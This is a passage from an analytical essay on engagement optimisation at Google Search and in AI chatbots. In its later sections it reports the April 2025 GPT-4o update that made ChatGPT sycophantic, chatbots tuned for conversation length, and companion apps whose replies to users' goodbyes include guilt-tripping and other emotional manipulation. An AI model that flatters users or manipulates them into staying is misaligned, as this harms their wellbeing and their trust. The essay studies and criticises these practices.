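The emails therefore show that advertising executives pressed the search team for growth and that the team's head thought the pressure was unhealthy, but they don't identify a change that made organic results worse. Outsiders still don't know what engineers did to the ranking. Google could help settle the matter by publishing the tests it ran before the March update, including its raters' scores for the old and new results.

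### More money from each search

Google could also meet its targets by earning more from each search. According to an internal presentation from 2018, which the Justice Department showed the court, revenue had grown by about 20% a year for several years, and higher revenue per search was making up for the shrinking contribution from the number of searches. The "heroic" engineering that Raghavan praised in March 2019 was also work on revenue per search.

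One method, "squashing", changed the auctions for ads. In a simplified auction, Google multiplies each advertiser's bid per click by the predicted chance of a click, and the highest score wins. The winner pays just enough per click to stay ahead of the runner-up. Suppose advertisers A and B each bid $4, and their ads have a 10% and a 5% chance of a click, respectively. A scores 0.40 and B scores 0.20, so A wins and pays $2 a click (0.20/0.10).

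With squashing, Google treats B's ad as more clickable than it is. If it counts B's 5% chance of a click as 7.5%, B's score rises to 0.30, and A has to pay $3 a click to stay ahead. A is worse off, but people searching still see its ad first. If A had bid only $2.50, its score would be 0.25 and B would win, even though people are half as likely to click B's ad. In that case, the person searching may be worse off.

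Google's own staff recognised the trade-off between ad quality and revenue. One 2018 document proposed to "Rank ads sub-optimally in exchange for more revenue". Another from that year reported that a team working on ads generally believed Google was probably showing too many low-quality ads at the expense of better ones. Adam Juda, a Google executive, testified that such changes produced "more fair prices", which were higher than before. The Justice Department chose these extracts to win a case, and some of the slides are heavily redacted, but Google's managers did not deny under oath that they could adjust prices in this way.

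Google also made ads harder to tell from results. Zitron notes that in May 2019 Google replaced the green "ad" label on phones with a small black one. It made a similar change on computers in January 2020. This redesign could lead people to click on ads they mistook for results. It came soon after a revenue emergency, but the timing alone does not prove that the emergency caused it.

The evidence that Google gave up some quality for money is therefore much stronger for ads than for organic results. The difference may not matter much to the person searching, because if ads fill the top of the screen, the best organic result is further down.

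### What Google learned from longer tests

Google's own research gives a commercial reason for restraint in showing ads. In *Focusing on the Long-term* (2015), the Google employees Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang studied "ads blindness", in which people who have seen or clicked on poor ads learn to ignore ads altogether. Good ads have the opposite effect, which they called "sightedness".

An ordinary A/B test misses this because people take time to learn. The researchers therefore showed two groups different ads for a long period, then showed both the same ads. If the groups still clicked at different rates, the earlier ads must have changed their habits. Suppose showing more ads raises revenue by 10% at first, but people gradually become 12% less likely to click. Revenue would end up about 3% lower than before (1.10 × 0.88 = 0.968).

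The research found that how much people learned to ignore ads depended on the quality of the ads and of the pages they led to. As a result, Google gave quality more weight in its auctions and halved the number of ads in mobile searches. As in Meta's experiment with fewer notifications, running a longer test benefited both the company and its users.

But Google struggled to apply this lesson to individual ads. In a 2019 document among the Justice Department's exhibits, Google staff wrote that they had tried and failed to estimate each ad's "blindness cost". The company could therefore know that bad ads lost it money on average without knowing which ones to remove. Avoiding ad blindness also protects only Google's revenue. If people keep clicking because they cannot tell ads from results, long-run revenue may look healthy while the service gets worse.

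The FTC has accused Amazon of making the opposite choice in its search results. Its 2023 lawsuit alleges that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, told executives to accept more ads that the company classed as "defects", meaning that they were irrelevant to shoppers' searches. According to the FTC, the ads brought in more money than Amazon lost by making shopping harder. Amazon disputes the case. If the allegation is true, it is more direct evidence of intent than anything in the Code Yellow emails, because it describes an instruction to accept a known loss of quality. However, like the strongest evidence against Google, it concerns ads.

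### Why people stay

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly. He relied partly on a 2020 study in which Google found that it could significantly reduce the quality of its search without losing search revenue. Mehta reasoned that only a monopolist can change a product without worrying that its users will go elsewhere.

The study shows that Google was free to worsen its results, but not that it did so. Mehta also accepted that Google's search engine was better than its competitors'. A forecast of steady revenue doesn't mean that people wouldn't notice the difference, since people who got terrible results in the Bing experiment brought in more money.

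The ruling went further on advertising. Mehta found that Google "has profitably raised prices substantially above the competitive level", according to a passage the Justice Department later quoted. He also found that text ads had become worse, because advertisers got less information about the searches that triggered their ads and could no longer opt out of having them matched to loosely related searches. These harms fall on the businesses that buy ads, and affect people searching only indirectly, if advertisers pass on the cost or the looser matching brings up irrelevant ads.

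Google's own documents suggest that many people never choose a search engine, although the company maintains that people choose Google because it is the best. Gizmodo's *New Google Trial Docs May Explain Why Search Sucks So Bad Now* (2023) quotes an internal slide saying that users "do not seem to make an active choice" of search engine. Another document reported that searches fell by 27% when Google was no longer set as the homepage. In 2021 Google paid $26.3 billion to be the default search engine in browsers and on phones, which suggests that it did not expect everyone to choose it otherwise.

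*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with American computer users that tested how far habit, rather than quality, keeps people with Google. When the researchers asked Google users to choose a search engine, Bing's share rose by only 1.1 percentage points, so most people were not staying with Google just to avoid the trouble of changing a setting. The researchers paid another group to use Bing for two weeks. Afterwards, 33% of those who had accepted the offer wanted to keep using Bing because it was better than they had expected. The researchers also changed some people's default to Bing, and many never changed it back.

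People stay with Google partly because they underestimate the alternatives and partly because they pay little attention to which search engine they are using. Neither reason shows that they like what Google has become. But two-thirds of the people who had given Bing a fair trial went back to Google, which supports the company's claim that most of its users prefer it.

Raghavan testified in October 2023 that Google's success was precarious and that its leaders feared becoming irrelevant to younger people, according to Barakat (2023). Saying this helped Google's defence in an antitrust case, but the fear is plausible. People can leave Google for TikTok or a chatbot without ever trying Bing, and Google's 2020 study predates ChatGPT.

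In September 2025 Mehta ruled on how to remedy Google's monopoly. He rejected the Justice Department's request to make Google sell Chrome, and he let it keep paying to be the default search engine. But he barred exclusive deals and ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors, which could help them improve their results. Google appealed against the monopoly ruling in January 2026, and the Justice Department appealed the following month for stronger measures. The order relies on competitors becoming good enough that Google would lose users if its results got worse. It doesn't set a standard for the quality of those results or limit how many ads Google can show.

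## AI chatbots and companions: do the earlier patterns recur?

People now ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT many questions they once typed into a search engine, and some also turn to chatbots for company. The companies that run them can measure return visits, conversation length and ratings, then adjust the product to raise those figures, as the owners of feeds do. Unlike a feed, which selects posts that other people have written, a chatbot writes each reply for the person who will read it, and users can tell it in plain words what they want.

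### Replies chosen for engagement

The makers of the companion app Chai openly set out to keep people talking. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the chatbot drafts several replies to a message, a second model scores them, and the app rejects the low-scoring ones. The second model learns from signals that the company collects automatically as people chat. This resembles the scoring step of a feed, except that the chatbot writes the candidates in response to each message. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, the method made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention by more than 30%.

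*Blending Is All You Need* (2024), also by chatbot developers, concedes that retention may not match what developers care about. It proposes measuring the average time each visitor spends instead, arguing that good conversations hold people for longer. YouTube reasoned the same way about watch time in 2012. But a conversation can also run long because the chatbot keeps misunderstanding the question, just as poor search results lead to more searches.

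### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The closest parallel to the feeds is an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the chatbot had become far too flattering.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, the company rates them with "reward signals" for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

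An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.8. If the ratings count half as much as the main signal, the frank reply wins by 1.05 to 1.00. If they count equally, the flattering reply wins by 1.4 to 1.3.

For the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The company had A/B tested several versions of ChatGPT. Users preferred the answers of one version, called HH, and were more likely to come back daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt wrong because it was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery, so the company had to weigh the team's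 unease against good user figures. It released HH because of the figures, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

Complaints began at once. One user mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

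A thumbs-up is a stated opinion as well as an action, so OpenAI was not simply ignoring what users said they wanted. YouTube turned to satisfaction surveys to correct the faults of watch time, but at OpenAI users' ratings probably added to the chatbot's flattery. Someone who rates a compliment straight after reading it reports how it felt, which may differ from what they want in an adviser. A person may also enjoy one compliment but find the fiftieth tiresome.

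OpenAI then added tests for flattery and said it would block a launch over a model's behaviour even if A/B tests looked good. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that the March version it restored was also too flattering, as OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, acknowledged. GPT-5, which replaced that version as the default in August 2025, was less likely to validate whatever users said, and some complained they had lost a friend. In October the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange", told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and circulated a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Google's advertising executives had raised a similar alarm over disappointing numbers in 2019.

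OpenAI planned to retire GPT-4o altogether on 13 February 2026. Only 0.1% of users still chose it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated to be about 100,000 people, but some of them protested strongly. Their protest shows that they were attached to the model, but not whether it was good for them.

The New York Times also identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. Some might have fallen ill anyway, so these cases do not show how often the chatbot was to blame. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI examined a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, and signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%, or about 1.2 million. OpenAI reported no comparison with similar people who do not use a chatbot.

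### Apps that argue with a goodbye

People sometimes say goodbye to a chatbot when they want to stop, and the company can then answer in a way that delays them. People scrolling through a feed rarely announce that they want to leave.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply to the goodbye was emotionally manipulative, for example by making the user feel guilty or ignoring the goodbye. They judged 59% of PolyBuzz's replies manipulative, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's and 13.5% of Chai's, an average of 37.4% across the five apps. They found no manipulative replies from Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit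 corporation.

The audit shows what the apps do, but not why. On Character.ai, for instance, users create many of the characters, and a clingy one may reflect its author's taste for melodrama. Flourish gave no such replies, which shows that a company can avoid them.

To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes, send a goodbye and receive one of six answers at random. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

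| Answer to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Further messages |
|---|---|---|
| A polite farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| A hint that it had one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| A pretence of grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| A complaint that the user had not answered | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Surprise that the user was leaving already | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| A plea that it needed the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

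The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, is closer to the rise in messages than to the rise in time, which was about sixfold. The extra time was under a minute and a half. The hint kept people chatting by making them curious rather than by making the chat more enjoyable, and in a second experiment it raised curiosity without raising enjoyment. Among 250 people who wrote back after a manipulative answer, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. This is close to a direct measurement of what Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness.

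An important weakness of the experiment is that the researchers told participants when to say goodbye and supplied the words, so some may not have been ready to stop. Between 11.5% and 23.2% of real conversations from two chatbots and an earlier experiment contained a farewell, which limits how often an app could use the trick.

In a final experiment, people who read the plea or the arm-grabbing answer were more inclined to stop using the app. The hint did not have that effect, although it had kept people longest. An A/B test that tracked time and cancellations could therefore favour the hint, even if nobody at the company intended to manipulate users.

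### Do chatbots leave people lonelier?

The best evidence on ordinary chatbot use comes from an experiment modelled on the studies that paid people to leave Facebook. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned some to give up AI assistants for two weeks and others for one day, and used a browser extension to block 36 web addresses.

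Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group, and those participants saw more people in person. The researchers detected no effect on mood, wider well-being or time spent working. Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some reported asking relatives or colleagues for things, such as recipes, that they would otherwise have asked a chatbot for. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness remained, at 0.16 SD among those who answered.

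The participants knew which group they were in, and the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus, against $5.71 for the others. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. The researchers adjusted for the dropouts, but the effect is small enough for such differences to matter. The result also concerns a side effect of using AI, not time that people wished they had spent elsewhere. Someone who gets a recipe from AI instead of phoning their mother misses out on the call, but may be content with the quick answer.

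It is also unclear whether giving up AI for a while weakens the habit. Afterwards, the two-week group reported using it less than the others did, but the ChatGPT records that some of them shared showed no significant difference.

In an earlier trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). Those who used it most ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after allowing for how they had started. The MIT Media Lab itself notes that these correlations do not establish a cause, although news reports often cite the trial as proof that heavy use makes people lonely. Participants chose how long to use ChatGPT each day, and a person having a lonely month may talk to a chatbot more.

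The researchers did randomly assign the kind of chatbot. People given an expressive, emotionally engaging voice version used it for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 minutes for a neutral voice and 4.4 for text. So design can affect how long people use a chatbot, although part of the gap between voice and text may be because speaking takes longer than reading.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika or playing word games. They found no significant difference in loneliness or social health between the groups. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that in a follow-up four weeks later, the word games proved more habit-forming than the companion. With so few participants, the trial could easily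 have missed an effect as small as the one Zhao and colleagues found. It also provides little evidence about people who seek out a companion because they are lonely, since participants were assigned to the groups at random.

### Liking it less and wanting it more

If a chatbot held people against their wishes, one might expect them to want it more while enjoying it less. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested for this in 2,028 British adults, who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of one model, from cold and formal to very warm, by adding or subtracting a pattern in its internal calculations. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and tried to build a relationship with the user.

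In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. Yet people with a warm version felt sadder when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future, though a month with a warm version did not measurably improve their emotional or social health. Moderately warm versions attracted people most, and the typical model released in 2025 was nearly that warm.

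About 23% of all participants came to want the chatbot more, measured by sadness at the end of conversations, while liking it less. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person fell into this group. The sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. The researchers also required the daily chats, so the trial does not show that anybody talked for longer than they meant to. It most clearly shows companies that ratings from a first conversation overstate how much people will like a warm chatbot a month later, a fault that OpenAI's short-term feedback shared.

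Flattery from a chatbot may also make contact with other people less satisfying by comparison. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss personal matters with an AI every other day for three weeks. Participants who used a flattering version rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for those who used a neutral one. The flattered group spent just as much time with other people, so the harm, if the small difference is real, is in how they felt about that time.

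### What it costs to steer a chatbot

Users can refuse conversations they do not want or ask for something different. Shirali models the burden this places on people trying to steer an engagement-maximising system. One example is a therapy chatbot that can simply affirm what a client says, which feels good and keeps the client talking but delays progress. The client decides deliberately whether to start a conversation, but how long it lasts depends on impulse. If the chatbot learns from the length of conversations, it will keep affirming.

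The client can teach it otherwise by turning down affirming conversations, but loses whatever comfort they would have brought. Let *A* be the value of an affirming conversation to the client and *B* the higher value of a challenging one. When other users' habits have made affirmation the default, refusing pays only if

number of conversations the client plans ahead > B / (B − A)

If B is 10 and A is 6, the client has to look more than 2.5 conversations ahead. If A is 9, the client has to look more than 10 conversations ahead. Steering is therefore hardest when the tempting option is nearly as good as the better one, although the client then also loses less by giving in.

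A way to signal displeasure lowers the threshold. If sending the signal costs the client *c*, and *c* is small, the condition becomes

number of conversations planned ahead > (B − A × L + c) / (B − A)

where *L* is the length of a challenging conversation divided by that of an affirming one. With A = 9, challenging conversations half as long, and a cost of 0.5, the threshold falls from 10 to 6. The client can also accept about half of the affirming conversations instead of refusing them all, because the signal does some of the work.

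A chatbot should be easier to steer than a feed, because a user can type "stop flattering me" in a few seconds, though the instruction helps only if the company has trained the model to put it ahead of whatever pleased other users. Kirk and colleagues altered their model's internal calculations partly because participants would find it harder to override the resulting trait with instructions.

People also have to want the change. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They were more likely to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often praised its objective advice. OpenAI now lets customers pick a personality such as "candid" or "friendly". This will suit people who know they want candour, but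 it may also give many others more flattery.

### Why chatbots may differ from feeds

Most people use general chatbots to get something done. In a study of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations that Zhao and colleagues cite, relationships and personal reflection accounted for only 1.9% of messages. Someone who needs a spreadsheet formula can check whether it works and leave. Warmth is not much use to them, and participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial rated the warm versions no more helpful than the cold ones. A company that wasted the time of users with practical tasks could lose them to a competitor.

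Many chatbot users also pay a subscription that does not rise with the number of messages they send. As with dating apps, this gives the company no reason to prolong a session, but it still has a reason to keep the customer for another month. Companion apps have mixed incentives. When De Freitas and colleagues audited them, PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried advertisements, and every app except Flourish sold extras. Advertising alone does not explain the apps' manipulative replies to users' goodbyes, because Chai had fewer of them than Replika and Character.ai.

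OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokeswoman told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company pays attention to whether people return because this shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. This is the argument from revealed preference again, and HH passed the test of whether people return. OpenAI also publishes a Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave. The October 2026 version says models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of it, which puts stated preferences first. Published rules give outsiders a standard to hold the company to, but the Model Spec already discouraged flattery when OpenAI released HH.

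Character.AI, the company behind one of the audited apps, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism. It had been worth over $1 billion and had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. These facts do not establish that the lawsuits caused the bankruptcy, or that users left because they felt manipulated. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for over $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI says the service will continue and adults' data will go to the new owner, who will therefore have the records of their conversations.

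### What only the companies can measure

Outsiders can test what a chatbot says to a simulated user and pay volunteers to use one or give it up, but they cannot see how millions of people respond to small changes in tone. OpenAI has not published the figures from its test of HH, so outsiders cannot tell how much more often users came back, or whether the effect would have lasted. Companion app companies know how many real users say goodbye, what answer they get and how long they then stay. Their records could also show whether they tested different answers and kept the ones that delayed people most.

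Even those records would not show how long people had wanted to talk. Self-set limits like those in Allcott and colleagues' experiment would help, but none of the chatbot trials described here offered them. The trials provide evidence about loneliness, attachment and the effect of a manipulative goodbye, but they do not estimate how much chatbot use is unwanted.
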